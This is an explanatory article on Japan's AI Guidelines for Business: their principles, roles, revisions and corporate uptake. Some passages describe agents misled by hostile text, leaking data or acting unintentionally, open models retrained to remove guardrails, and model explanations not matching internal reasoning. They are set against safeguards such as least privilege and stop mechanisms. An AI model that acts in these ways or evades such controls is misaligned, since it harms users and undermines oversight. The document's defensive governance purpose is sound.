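# Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: contents, revisions, uptake and the debate over voluntary rules

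## What are the AI Guidelines for Business, and what do they ask of companies?

The AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン) are a Japanese government document on how companies should manage the risks of artificial intelligence while still benefiting from it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issue them jointly. The first version, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0*, came out on 19 April 2024. The current one, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, dates from 31 March 2026. The Guidelines are soft law, meaning official guidance that is not itself illegal to ignore and carries no legal penalty of its own. Companies must still comply with existing statutes such as the Act on the Protection of Personal Information.

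The ministries explain in the preface why they set goals and left the means to companies. Japan hopes that AI will make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The ministries also warn that a company may lose business if the public finds its efforts inadequate. In Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026), two of the firm's lawyers describe the Guidelines as increasingly a de facto standard in Japan. They add that if a company skips its risk analysis and an autonomous AI system then causes an accident, the omission could help to establish liability under contract, tort or product liability law. The firm sells advice on AI risk, so it has an interest in stressing this danger, and it concedes that there are very few precedents.

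### Where the Guidelines came from

The Guidelines replaced three older documents. MIC wrote two of them, the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions (July 2017) and the AI Utilization Guidelines (August 2019). METI wrote the third, the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, whose version 1.1 appeared in January 2022. MIC and METI's slide summary, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), describes the 2017 document as principles for people developing AI and the 2019 document as principles for people using it. METI's text was more practical, with action goals for companies and hypothetical cases showing how they might meet them. A firm that both built and used AI therefore had to reconcile three texts from two ministries.

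All of these are based on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in March 2019. The Principles name three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The ministries carried these values into the Guidelines as "basic philosophies" and treat them as fixed however the technology changes.

The government's AI Strategy Council pushed for the merger in May 2023. Its paper said that Japan should promote the development, provision and use of AI but also needed "guardrails" against the risks, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino (飯野), 2024), slides by a METI official. The ministries started from that paper, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (MIC and METI, 2024), their outline of the first version. Generative AI was the pressing concern by then. The preface to the current text singles it out as a source of risks that earlier AI did not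 carry, among them disinformation and infringement of intellectual property. By the count in the ministries' outline, about 100 experts from companies, universities and consumer groups gave opinions on the draft, before and alongside a public consultation in early 2024.

### Developers, providers and business users

The ministries sort businesses into three groups by what they do with AI. An AI developer develops or researches AI systems. It gathers and prepares data, trains and tests models, and keeps adjusting them after release. An AI provider builds AI systems into applications, products or processes and supplies them to others. An AI business user uses AI systems or services in its own work. Public bodies count as businesses under the guidelines, so a city office that uses a chatbot is an AI business user.

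One organisation can hold several of these roles at once, sometimes through different departments. The full Japanese appendix, MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), gives the example of a hiring tool. Company A's development department is the developer because it trains a model on past application forms and recruiters' decisions about them. The company's systems and personnel-development departments are the provider. Recruiters across the corporate group are the business users because they consult the model's output when screening applications.

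The line between provider and business user depends partly on whether the customer acquires an AI system or buys an AI service. MIC explains in a footnote that a customer who acquires a system owns it and so has the job of running it, whereas the provider runs a service.

Two groups fall outside the Guidelines. The first is data providers, the companies and individuals who supply data for AI. The business that receives the data is responsible for it. The second is what the ministries call non-business users: people who use AI outside business, and people who do not use AI in business themselves but benefit from it or are harmed by it, such as the job applicants in the hiring example. Businesses have duties towards non-business users, who have none themselves under the Guidelines.

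### The ten common guiding principles

Ten principles apply to developers, providers and business users. Each business carries out the first seven itself and pursues the last three with governments, municipalities and communities. The table gives one concrete demand for each principle and the verb that introduces the principle in the English text of Version 1.2.

| Principle | One concrete demand | Verb |
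|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric | Do not make, supply or use AI whose purpose is to manipulate people's decisions or emotions improperly | "should" |
| 2. Safety | Decide beforehand how to respond if a system becomes unsafe, so that the response can start quickly | "should" |
| 3. Fairness | Consider having a person step in, so that the AI does not decide alone, and guard against that person simply trusting the machine | "important" |
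| 4. Privacy protection | Draw up and publish a privacy policy | "important" |
| 5. Ensuring security | Check that the connections between systems are the ones that normal operation needs | "important" |
| 6. Transparency | Keep logs of training, of inputs and outputs, and of the grounds for the AI's decisions, as far as the volume of data allows | "important" |
| 7. Accountability | Appoint a person who answers for the business's accountability | "important" |
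| 8. Education and literacy | Make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it for their task | "expected" |
| 9. Fair competition | Help to keep the market around AI competitive | "expected" |
| 10. Innovation | Follow standard specifications where they exist, and make systems work with those of others | "expected" |

The wording gets weaker down the list, which matters because nothing in the document is compulsory. The guidelines use "should" for human rights and physical safety, "important" for fairness, privacy and transparency, and only "expected" for the social aims. Fair competition has the least detail of the ten principles, with a single sentence and no steps under it.

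The transparency principle does not require companies to disclose their algorithms or source code, and the ministries allow for trade secrets. The ministries do not rank the principles, although they acknowledge that the principles can conflict. A developer may improve accuracy at the expense of privacy or fairness, for example, or privacy at the expense of transparency. The developer has to resolve such conflicts by considering the business risk and the effect on society.

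The Guidelines follow a risk-based approach, in which companies match the effort they put into a safeguard to the size and likelihood of the harm. The Japanese text, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), adds that companies should proceed voluntarily and take their limited resources into account. The official English version mistranslates this as advice to "positively process these activities with limited resources". That version is provisional and contains other errors. In the Japanese safety principle, "should" applies to harm to life, body and property, while the weaker "important" applies to harm to people's minds. The English version uses "should" for all four. Kitahama also found a mismatch in one of the definitions. A company that needs to know exactly how strong a demand is has to read the Japanese text.

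### From principle to duty: security and fairness

Parts 3, 4 and 5 of the main text turn the principles into separate duties for developers, providers and business users. Each duty has a code made up of the role's initial, the principle's number and a roman numeral. For example, D-5 i is a developer's first duty under principle 5, security. Where the ministries list no extra duty for a role, the common principle still applies.

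The division of duties among developers, providers and business users is clearest for security. A developer should build in protection throughout development, in a way that suits its chosen technology (D-5 i), an approach known as security by design. Because new methods of attack keep appearing, the developer should also keep working out what they imply for each step of development after the system is finished (D-5 ii). The provider should likewise apply security by design when supplying the system (P-5 i). Once the service is running, it should keep up with the latest risks and deal with vulnerabilities (P-5 ii). The business user has fewer duties. It should follow the provider's security instructions and take care not to enter confidential information improperly (U-5 i). This depends on the provider writing usable instructions, so other items in Part 4 ask providers to explain foreseeable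 risks, failures and proper use to their customers.

Responsibility for fairness is harder to divide, because bias can enter at any point. The ministries accept that nobody can remove every bias from training data, so they ask developers to take reasonable measures on data quality, train on representative data, and check the system for unfair bias (D-3 i). They define unfair bias as bias that disadvantages particular people or groups without a rational explanation. They also ask developers to look for bias in other parts of the system, including users' prompts and the outside services from which the model draws information (D-3 ii).

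The provider should ensure that the data is fair when it supplies the AI system, and regularly evaluate the model's inputs, outputs and grounds for decisions (P-3 i). If it finds bias, it should press the developer to re-examine the model. It should also check whether the user interface arbitrarily limits people's choices. The business user should enter fair data, watch for biased prompts, and take responsibility for deciding whether to rely on the output (U-3 i).

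Under D-3, Company A's development department would check whether past recruiters had favoured some group of applicants, since the hiring tool's model learns from their decisions. Under P-3, the systems department would keep checking the results after launch. U-3 applies to the recruiters, as does a duty under the accountability principle (U-7 i) that is among the most specific in the document. A business that uses AI output to help evaluate a particular person should tell that person so, have a human make the judgment with automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system too much) in mind, and explain the result if the person asks.

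The main part gives no measure of fairness, such as a statistical test or an acceptable gap between groups. It also does not explain how a recruiter told to enter data "for which fairness is guaranteed" can recognise such data. The ministries deliberately leave methods to the appendix and the final choice to the company, so two companies could do very different amounts of work and both believe they had followed D-3.

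### The Hiroshima principles for advanced AI

An additional set of principles from the G7 covers the most advanced AI systems, which the ministries say include cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI. The Hiroshima AI Process began after the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by December it had produced a policy framework with twelve guiding principles. The ministries reproduce these principles in Part 2.

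Eleven of the twelve come from a list the G7 published on 30 October 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. They include finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what it can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible. The G7 then extended the eleven to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", because some make sense only for developers. The twelfth, which applies to everyone, is to promote trustworthy and responsible use, including by improving one's own digital literacy and that of others.

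For developers of advanced systems, Part 3 adds the Hiroshima code of conduct, which spells out the eleven principles and is much more specific than the ten common principles. The first article covers internal and independent external testing before and after release, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers should consider whether the system could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it has offensive cyber capabilities, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. Under another article, developers should publish a transparency report with every significant new release. However, the ministries only encourage developers to refer to the code.

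Outsiders can see any of this only through a reporting framework, which the G7 agreed in December 2024 and has run with the OECD since February 2025. Developers of advanced AI answer questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. By March 2026, according to the ministries, 25 organisations had submitted answers, nine of them Japanese companies. Participants reported that the exercise improved coordination between their teams and let them compare their governance with international standards, but they are a small group of volunteers describing their own experience.

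### Agile governance

The principles and duties describe results. For the process inside a company, the Guidelines rely on agile governance instead of fixed rules. Agile governance is a repeated cycle of analysing risks, setting goals, designing, operating and evaluating. This structure comes from METI's 2022 document. The ministries reason that technology and social expectations change so quickly that a company's goals will change too, and fixed rules would become outdated.

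The cycle starts with an analysis of the environment and the risks. The company considers what good or harm a system could do over its whole life, how well the public accepts that kind of system, and how mature the technology is. It then decides whether to develop, provide or use the system. If it goes ahead, it sets governance goals, often as an "AI policy", which should fit its wider aims.

The next stage is system design, where "system" means the company's responsible staff and procedures for managing AI, not the software. The company then operates this system and tells outsiders about its goals and how it is meeting them. In the evaluation stage, it monitors whether the system works and improves it. Finally, when outside conditions change, for instance after new regulation, the company returns to the first step, repeats the risk analysis and revises its goals if necessary.

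Appendix 2 breaks the cycle into behavioural goals. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists fourteen of them, some with subdivisions, and gives the wording of the first. Under goal 1-1, a business, led by its management, should be clear about why it develops, provides or uses AI, understand the unintended risks as well as the benefits, report them to management, and update that understanding at suitable times. Each goal comes with practice guidelines and practical examples. The practice guidelines for 1-1 are to identify the risks in terms of the company's own business and set up a way to report them promptly to management. The practical example adds that managers may do the examination themselves instead of leaving it to the officer in charge.

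That emphasis on management is present throughout the scheme. The ministries ask executives to treat AI governance as an early investment in growth, not as a cost. This makes sense because, with no regulator checking, the cycle continues only if someone senior in the company wants it to.

### The appendices, the checklist and the worksheet

The main part explains the guidelines' aims and what they ask of companies, and the appendix explains how to do it. The English main part has 41 pages, while page references in Kitahama show that the English appendix has more than 160. The English appendix also omits three of the nine appendices (7, 8 and 9), which the ministries publish only in Japanese and as separate files.

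Appendix 1 provides background for everyone. It explains how AI systems learn, gives examples of who is the developer, provider and business user in different services, and sets out AI's benefits and risks. Appendix 2 covers governance. It includes the behavioural goals and describes actual practices at the city of Kobe and ten companies, including NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank and Amazon Web Services.

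Appendices 3, 4 and 5 are for developers, providers and business users respectively. They go through the coded duties one by one, adding points to note, specific methods and further reading. A company looking for ways to carry out D-3, for example, would start in Appendix 3, which also contains the Hiroshima code.

Appendix 6 explains what to watch for when using METI's 2018 contract guidelines on AI and data now. The ministries' outline distinguishes contracts for using a general-purpose AI service, customising a system and developing a new one, which raise different points for negotiation. Appendix 7 contains the checklist and worksheet. Appendix 8 follows an invented case through the roles of developer, provider and business user to show where they have to cooperate. Appendix 9 matches the Guidelines with overseas texts, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the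 US standards institute NIST. This should save work for companies that already follow one of those texts.

The outline gives an order for using Appendix 7. A company first reads the main part and the relevant appendices. It then uses the checklist to see what it is already doing. The checklist condenses the main part into the ten principles and the important items under each. A second checklist covers the Hiroshima principles for companies that need it, and another form is for checking governance against Appendix 2. Finally, the company uses the worksheet to work out how to fill the gaps. It should decide who is responsible before starting the worksheet, and it should write in a date for the next review.

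The ministries intend companies to rewrite both forms. A firm can drop worksheet items it does not need, and the full Japanese appendix describes sample entries for a developer, a provider and a business user as models. MIC likewise describes the contents of the whole appendix as examples of ways to meet the aims of the main part. They do not cover every principle, and companies do not have to carry them all out as written. Each company should decide which measures to prioritize and which to leave out.

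## How do the Guidelines treat generative AI and AI agents, and what has each revision changed?

The Guidelines cover generative AI mainly in the appendix, in the list of AI's risks and the notes for each kind of business, and have no chapter on it. The ministries also covered AI agents and AI-driven machines by adding to existing text, and the officials who draft the revisions now concede that the result is not well organised.

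### The risk table

The ministries sort 21 examples of risk into two classes. Technical risks come mainly from AI systems. Societal risks exist without AI, but AI can cause them or make them worse.

| Class | Subcategory | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Training and input | Attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) |
| Technical | Output | False output; biased or inconsistent output |
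| Technical | After the output | Decisions that nobody can adequately explain |
| Societal | Ethics and law | Improper use of personal information, discriminatory output, excessive dependence, deliberate misuse |
| Societal | Economic activity | Leaks of confidential information, infringement of intellectual property, financial loss |
| Societal | Information space | Disinformation, damage to democracy, loss of diversity and inclusion |
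| Societal | Environment | Energy consumption |

MIC and METI warn in their outline of the appendix that the table is "just one example". It does not cover every risk, some of the cases are hypothetical, and some call for action by public institutions as well as companies. The ministries also write in the appendix that a risk is not in itself a reason to hold back from AI. They say companies should weigh risks against benefits and use AI actively, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) from the news site 日本時事新聞.

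Some of the government's own advisers have criticised the list. At a March 2026 meeting, a member of METI's expert group on the Guidelines argued that unemployment and the concentration of data and profits should be removed from it because no single company can do anything about them (METI, *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨*, 2026). In the February minutes, another member could not tell where deepfake pornography belonged and suspected that it would end up under "misuse" (METI, *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨*, 2026).

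A second table links each risk to the relevant common guiding principles and to the duties of developers, providers and business users. For false and biased output, the ministries list the principles of human-centric, safety, fairness, and education and literacy. Under safety, the developer should train on appropriate data, design the system with possible harm in mind and make proper use easier. The provider should take measures against the same harms and supply the system in a way that supports proper use. The business user's only duty is to use the system with safety in mind. A company can therefore start from a particular risk and find its own duties.

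On the main risks of generative AI, the ministries' advice is uneven:

- **False output.** The ministries classify hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements, as a technical risk. They added a note in Version 1.2 that it can have benefits too.
- **Disinformation.** This is a societal risk, and the human-centric principle already asks companies to recognise it and take countermeasures.
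- **Confidential data.** The older advice concerned what staff type into a system. In Version 1.2 the ministries added the danger that an AI agent sends data out by itself.
- **Intellectual property.** Since Version 1.1 the ministries have asked companies to keep illegal content out of training data and to respond within reason to enquiries from rights holders. A separate government code of August 2026 also deals with training data.
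- **Over-reliance.** Version 1.2 distinguishes psychological dependence on AI from letting it make one's decisions, and has new text on risks in education.

### Versions 1.0, 1.01 and 1.1

Version 1.01 came out on 22 November 2024, seven months after Version 1.0. It was probably a minor correction, since a member of METI's expert group counted Version 1.2 as only the second update.

Version 1.1, dated 28 March 2025, changed much more. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune compared it with Version 1.01 and found new guidance on multimodal generative AI, which handles images or sound as well as text. Under this guidance, companies should point out that such systems can spread misinformation, reproduce bias and infringe intellectual property, and should keep human judgment involved. The ministries also defined unfair bias, asked companies to respond to people harmed by an AI evaluation, and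 began dividing risks into technical and societal ones.

The Guidelines described retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as promising. In RAG, a system looks up outside documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The Guidelines said this was likely to reduce hallucinations, make sources clearer and save the cost of retraining.

Version 1.1 had very little on AI agents. In *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点*, a paper of 2 December 2025 for MIC's expert group on AI governance (AIガバナンス検討会), the group's secretariat found that Version 1.1 did not define agents, listed only one benefit (higher productivity), and warned in a footnote that they might make some risks more complex and serious. One member thought the term was missing altogether. Version 1.1 had nothing on physical AI.

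### Version 1.2: agents and physical AI

Version 1.2, released in March 2026, defines an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a specific goal. The secretariat collected companies' definitions before settling on this one. Google's includes reasoning, planning and memory, and Accenture's includes a large language model and a set of tools. The ministries' definition requires none of these, so it covers much more than the agents companies now build on language models.

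Physical AI uses sensors to gather information about its surroundings, processes it with an AI model, works out for itself how to reach a set goal, and acts through motors or other machinery. The ministries give autonomous driving systems and mobile robots as examples of physical AI, and travel-booking and sales-support services as examples of agents, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, 2026).

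METI's expert group disagreed about whether to define AI agents and physical AI so soon. One member wanted to wait until the OECD finished its own definition of agents. Another doubted that anyone could clearly separate physical AI from autonomous robots. The ministries went ahead with both definitions but confined "agentic AI" to footnotes and brief mentions. The December paper had described agentic AI as a system in which several agents make decisions and act towards a goal. Such systems were already on the market, and the paper gave the example of Nomatica, an advertising service from Hakuhodo Technologies in which specialist agents debate and assess proposals.

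MIC and METI's slides on the revision, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), set out the new risks. An agent may act in ways that nobody intended. Attackers have more ways to target it because it takes in information by many routes and connects to outside services, and they can mislead it with ordinary sentences. Its complexity makes it harder to control. When it works with outside systems, it may also send out internal data, including the contents of any database it can access. The ministries also added the malicious use of AI-written code to the risks.

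AI systems can take unintended actions even when no one is attacking them. In one incident described in the December paper, a voice assistant ordered an expensive product because of something a child said while playing. News reports about it then set off similar orders elsewhere.

### Safeguards, and the doubts about them

The two main safeguards are least privilege and human judgment. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The ministries ask all three kinds of business to keep data to a minimum, and providers to restrict the tools and systems an agent can connect to. Providers should also build in a way for people to intervene. Business users should use it wherever an output could do serious harm, and regularly check the record of the agent's actions.

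Human involvement is a weaker safeguard than least privilege, which still works when the reviewer is careless. A member of METI's expert group warned in March that human involvement does not always reduce risk and sometimes removes the point of using AI. The member asked the ministries to work out when a person is needed, so that companies do not assume that any human involvement is enough. The ministries' own warning about automation bias supports this, since a reviewer who approves everything provides no protection.

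In another addition, for developers, the ministries warn that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is only producing a plausible explanation, not describing the internal process behind the decision. This makes the logs recommended under the transparency principle less useful for auditing why an agent made a decision. A log of the agent's stated reasons shows only what it wrote, so a company still needs the record of its actions to find out what happened.

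The ministries also tell developers to confirm that a model is authentic. A member had pointed out in February that people retrain open models to remove their guardrails and then pass the models on. A provider cannot recall a model already in circulation, although it can block malicious customers of its own service.

### Discriminatory output and the size of a risk

Version 1.1 listed discriminatory output as a technical risk. The ministries moved it to the ethical and legal risks in Version 1.2, because whether an output is discriminatory depends on legal and ethical judgment as well as the technology. Biased output remains a technical risk. For example, a model that scores one group lower than another is biased in the technical sense, but someone still has to judge whether the difference is discriminatory.

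A METI adviser replied that discriminatory output is both technical and societal and fits neither class. The move makes little practical difference because the ministries link biased and discriminatory output to the same fairness duties.

More useful for companies is the new material on judging how large a risk is. Version 1.1 recommended a risk-based approach but left the method to companies, and some of them told the ministries that they lacked people who could carry out the analysis. The December paper proposed two formulas:

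- risk = severity of each case × number of people affected
- risk = loss from each accident × probability of an accident

The first works even when nobody knows the probability, but it depends on subjective judgment. The second gives a figure that a company can compare with the cost of a safeguard, but the inputs are hard to estimate. According to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, Version 1.2 calls for companies to assess each use of AI, class it as high, medium or low risk, and plan measures to match. The ministries refer companies for help to a report by the AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry body, and to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

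### Who is the developer?

Companies and advisers had complained that the three roles were hard to tell apart, and the ministries found that their own text was part of the problem. They defined a developer as a business that develops AI systems. But the diagram in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1”* (2025) showed the developer's work ending once it had tested the model, and the provider building the model into a system. The diagram also did not show who was responsible for adjusting a finished model.

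In Version 1.2 the ministries clarified that a developer does not necessarily build the whole system, and they assigned the disputed tasks as follows:

| Task | Role |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Developer |
| Specifying an API, the interface through which other software uses a model | Developer |
| Connecting a product to that API | Provider |
| Setting up retrieval from external data (RAG) | Provider |
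| Alignment by further training, so that the model follows human intentions and values | Developer |
| Alignment by guardrails and safe prompt design | Provider |

A business that fine-tunes a model and supplies the resulting system is both a developer and a provider. A business that uses a code-writing AI to build the AI system it supplies is both a business user and a provider.

These answers rest on a new definition of training as the process that sets or improves a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Putting examples or instructions in a prompt is not training, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. RAG is not training either. The ministries count it as inference, meaning the use of a trained model to produce output from new data. They also deleted a passage that recommended RAG to developers as a remedy for bias, since the retrieved documents may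 themselves be biased.

The new division is clearly defined but does not always match how companies work. For example, a provider may commission a developer to build its RAG system. Another adviser worried about giving providers too much to do. As models become more opaque, providers will often have to accept them as they are, and it is unclear how responsible they should be for faults they cannot inspect.

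### An example: a customer-service agent

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an existing language model on past customer enquiries and sells it as a customer-service agent. A retailer uses the agent on its website to answer questions and handle refunds. The software firm is both a developer and a provider, and the retailer is a business user. The company that made the original model is also a developer, and shoppers are non-business users.

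As a developer, the software firm should confirm that the original model is authentic, minimise the personal data in the old enquiries, and check those enquiries for unfair bias in how staff treated customers.

As a provider, the firm should add guardrails, write safe prompts and restrict the agent's access. For example, the agent might be able to look up the current shopper's order but not the whole customer database, and it might need a person's approval for large refunds. If the agent retrieves answers from the retailer's help pages, the firm should also set up that retrieval. It should explain the foreseeable risks to the retailer.

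The retailer should give the agent only the data it needs, tell shoppers that they are dealing with AI, and regularly check what the agent has done. The retailer's staff should make any decision that could seriously harm a shopper, such as closing an account on suspicion of fraud.

These measures overlap so that if one fails, others still offer protection. If a shopper tells the agent to reveal other customers' addresses, the guardrails may stop it from complying. If the guardrails fail, the agent still cannot access the addresses, and the retailer's checks should detect the attempt.

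The retailer would become a developer if it fine-tuned the agent again, but not if it only wrote its own prompts. By the same logic, it would take on a provider's task if it connected the agent to its own documents.

It is harder to say who was in control if the agent wrongly pays out a refund. The cause might be the model, the permissions the software firm chose or the retailer's approval procedure. One of METI's advisers wanted the ministries to examine in more detail which business could have controlled which decision, and at what point. The secretariat left civil liability to a separate METI study group.

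### The draft for March 2027

MIC's expert group discussed a draft of the new measures for the next version on 30 October 2026. The news site 日本時事新聞 described the papers in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The secretariat, which MIC and METI run with Japan's AI Safety Institute, found Version 1.2's measures for agents basic. It also found that they were not systematically organised, because the ministries had added them to text about older kinds of AI.

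The secretariat now proposes six groups of measures:

1. managing permissions and preventing misuse
2. controlling autonomous action
3. protecting the integrity of what the AI learns and remembers
4. managing connections with outside services and other agents
5. ensuring safety
6. preventing over-trust through design and training

Within these groups, each kind of business has its own tasks. Three of the measures show how the division works:

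| Measure | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit the data that the model consults | Keep permissions for tools and APIs to a minimum | Check regularly that the agent stays within its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Build in a circuit breaker that detects faults and halts the agent | Monitor the whole service | Set out a procedure for stopping the agent |
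| Human approval | Build the model on the assumption that people will intervene | Offer functions such as approval requests in a chat window | Design the approval procedure |

This would be a clear improvement for the retailer in the example. Under version 1.2, the retailer should check the agent's history. The draft adds that it should know in advance how to switch the agent off.

The December 2025 paper already had a table of measures for each role, under five headings that closely resemble the new groups. The measures included human approval for high-risk operations, encrypted communication between agents and rules on how long an agent's memory should last. The ministries published a thinner text in March 2026 and are now returning to the fuller plan.

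The draft also covers risks that Version 1.2 barely touched. Under the draft, companies should pay particular attention to keeping unified logs and reporting incidents where several agents work together. For physical AI, the safeguards the secretariat lists are limits on a machine's movement, safety devices that work independently of the software, emergency stop buttons and testing in simulation. METI's advisers had asked for fail-safe design in both February and March.

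日本時事新聞 doubts that small companies and local governments could manage everything on the business users' list, which seems written for organizations with a large firm's IT department. The secretariat has asked the experts whether any of the measures are too difficult and whether agents should have their own chapter.

The risk table is under review too. In August 2026 the ministries set up a nine-member working group chaired by Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川裕志), an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo. Its members include people from SoftBank, Rakuten, the insurer Tokio Marine and the medical AI company Ubie. Over meetings on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, the group moved from a list of risks to a policy for classifying them.

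Outsiders cannot tell what is being planned, because the secretariat has withheld its explanatory papers for all three meetings from the public and the minutes record only that members held a discussion. The group's rules require publication by default but allow exceptions, such as when the chair considers one necessary. 日本時事新聞 has called on the secretariat to publish at least an outline of the list and the classification policy, so that companies can compare them with their own checks.

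The experts will discuss the wording at one or two more meetings. After that, MIC plans to take the new version to its AI Network Society Promotion Council in early March 2027 and publish it later that month.

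## Do companies use the Guidelines?

Most of the companies that MIC has surveyed know the Guidelines, and by late 2025 just under half had used them. MIC's two surveys were small and went mainly to members of technology associations, so use among Japanese businesses in general is probably lower.

### The surveys of 2024 and 2025

MIC ran the first survey online from 2 to 18 October 2024, six months after Version 1.0 came out. It asked three associations with many AI businesses among their members to pass on the questionnaire: the Japan Deep Learning Association, the IT services association JISA and a corporate computing association, 企業情報化協会. MIC hoped for replies from about 50 companies and got them from 70, according to its *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). IT and communications businesses sent 61% of the responses. When MIC repeated the survey a year later, it added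 the AI Governance Association and the ITU Association of Japan.

| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | 3 | 5 |
| Responses | 80, from 70 companies | 120, from 112 companies |
| Knew the Guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared or used them company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them for AI governance | 40% | 46% |
| Had used the checklist or worksheet | 9% | No figure |
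| Did not know that these existed | 46% | No figure |

Respondents answered for their own departments. In 2024, another 11% had used only one of the older documents that the Guidelines replaced, 33% planned to use the Guidelines or the older documents, and 16% had no plans. MIC concluded in February 2025 that many companies knew about the Guidelines but could not put them to use, and that use might spread quickly if the ministry could show them how. In autumn 2025, the share that had used the Guidelines was six points higher.

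The checklist and worksheet were used least, by only seven respondents. However, the ministries intend companies to adapt these forms, so a company that had drawn up its own version might have answered that it did not use them.

### How much the figures show

The increase from 40% to 46% may be due to chance. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points even if MIC had chosen respondents at random, which it did not. The rise in company-wide sharing or use is harder to attribute to chance, but the pool of respondents had changed to include members of the AI Governance Association. They presumably joined because they care about AI governance, so adding them could raise the figure even if no company had changed what it did.

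At a meeting in March, Jitsuzumi (実積), one of MIC's advisers, said that the survey had gone mainly to the Guidelines' core audience, all of whom should ideally be using them, so MIC should report the figures as a sign that the work was only half done (MIC's minutes, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要*, 2026). An official agreed that surveying IT associations had raised the awareness score. The official added that MIC had also surveyed local governments and fewer of them knew the Guidelines, but gave no percentage.

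The survey may also undercount use. Another adviser, Ochiai (落合), noted in February that safety standards for the financial sector already include parts of the Guidelines. A bank that follows those standards is applying the Guidelines indirectly and may not know it. Ochiai also asked what "use" meant in the survey. The official replied that MIC had not defined it and had let respondents decide, according to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回） 議事概要* (2026). A "yes" could therefore mean anything from reading the Guidelines once to rebuilding an audit around them.

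MIC's surveys covered awareness, use and governance but not accidents or complaints, so they cannot show whether companies that use the Guidelines cause less harm with AI than companies that do not.

A much wider survey began on 7 October 2026, covering 14 associations under MIC, 18 under METI, and local governments, with answers due by 28 October. On 31 October 日本時事新聞 reported that the survey was still in progress and gave the 2025 figures as the latest. The new results should be a better guide to businesses outside IT. However, a fall in the headline percentages would not mean that use had declined, because the respondents will again be different.

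### What companies do with them

Companies use the Guidelines mostly to write rules for themselves. The secretariat's paper of December 2025 gives the number of respondents for each kind of use:

| Use | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Writing or updating internal rules | 41 |
| Sharing the Guidelines internally as a reference | 30 |
| Reviewing AI risks and picking out the most important | 23 |
| Passing the content on to other companies or departments | 12 |
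| Training staff in AI governance | 11 |
| Contracts and quality agreements | 10 |

Some respondents described how they use the Guidelines. One company added points from them to the risk assessment in its information security system. Another reviews its checklist and governance structure every time the ministries publish a revision. A third has its staff read the text together at the start of each development project. Others consult it when they review contracts.

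Fujitsu turned the ten common guiding principles into a set of *karuta*, a traditional Japanese card game, which it uses to train employees, including its AI researchers. The company also played the game with pupils at a secondary school in November 2025, and anyone can download the cards for free.

Companies do not give all the principles equal attention. In 2025 MIC asked respondents to choose up to five aspects of governance that mattered most to them. Security came first with 67 votes, followed by false information with 59 and privacy with 48. Only 18 chose human involvement in decisions, 11 chose bias in the technology and one chose fair competition. The order was much the same in 2024. These companies seem to focus on failures that would quickly hurt their own business and think less about harms that fall mainly on other people, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased model.

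The AI Governance Association comes closest to measuring how well companies do. It built a self-assessment tool, AI Governance Navi, partly on the Guidelines. Fifteen companies tried it in 2024, according to the association's *AIGAのご紹介と「AIガバナンスナビ」から見える企業実務の課題* (2024). They averaged 2.70 overall and more than 3 for organisation, such as having a central team in charge, but scored lower on transparency. Companies grade themselves, so the scores may be generous. In February 2026 the association told MIC's advisers that transparency was still weak, as was staffing, and that it was running study sessions on both.

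The association also surveyed 115 member companies in 2025, and 47 replied. About nine in ten of those did not know whether their outside partners and suppliers were using AI, so they could not assess any resulting risks. The companies that had done the most work on governance were also the most aware of such gaps.

### SoftBank, LY Corporation and ASPIC

SoftBank, one of the companies featured in Appendix 2, drew on the Guidelines for its governance rules and for the criteria staff use to check the risks of each AI project. The committee that discusses those risks and the internal auditors also use the Guidelines as a standard. SoftBank trains all employees, including executives, with them and refers to them when discussing AI with customers. The chair of MIC's expert group thought referring to them was especially helpful with smaller customers, because SoftBank can point them to a systematic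 government document in Japanese.

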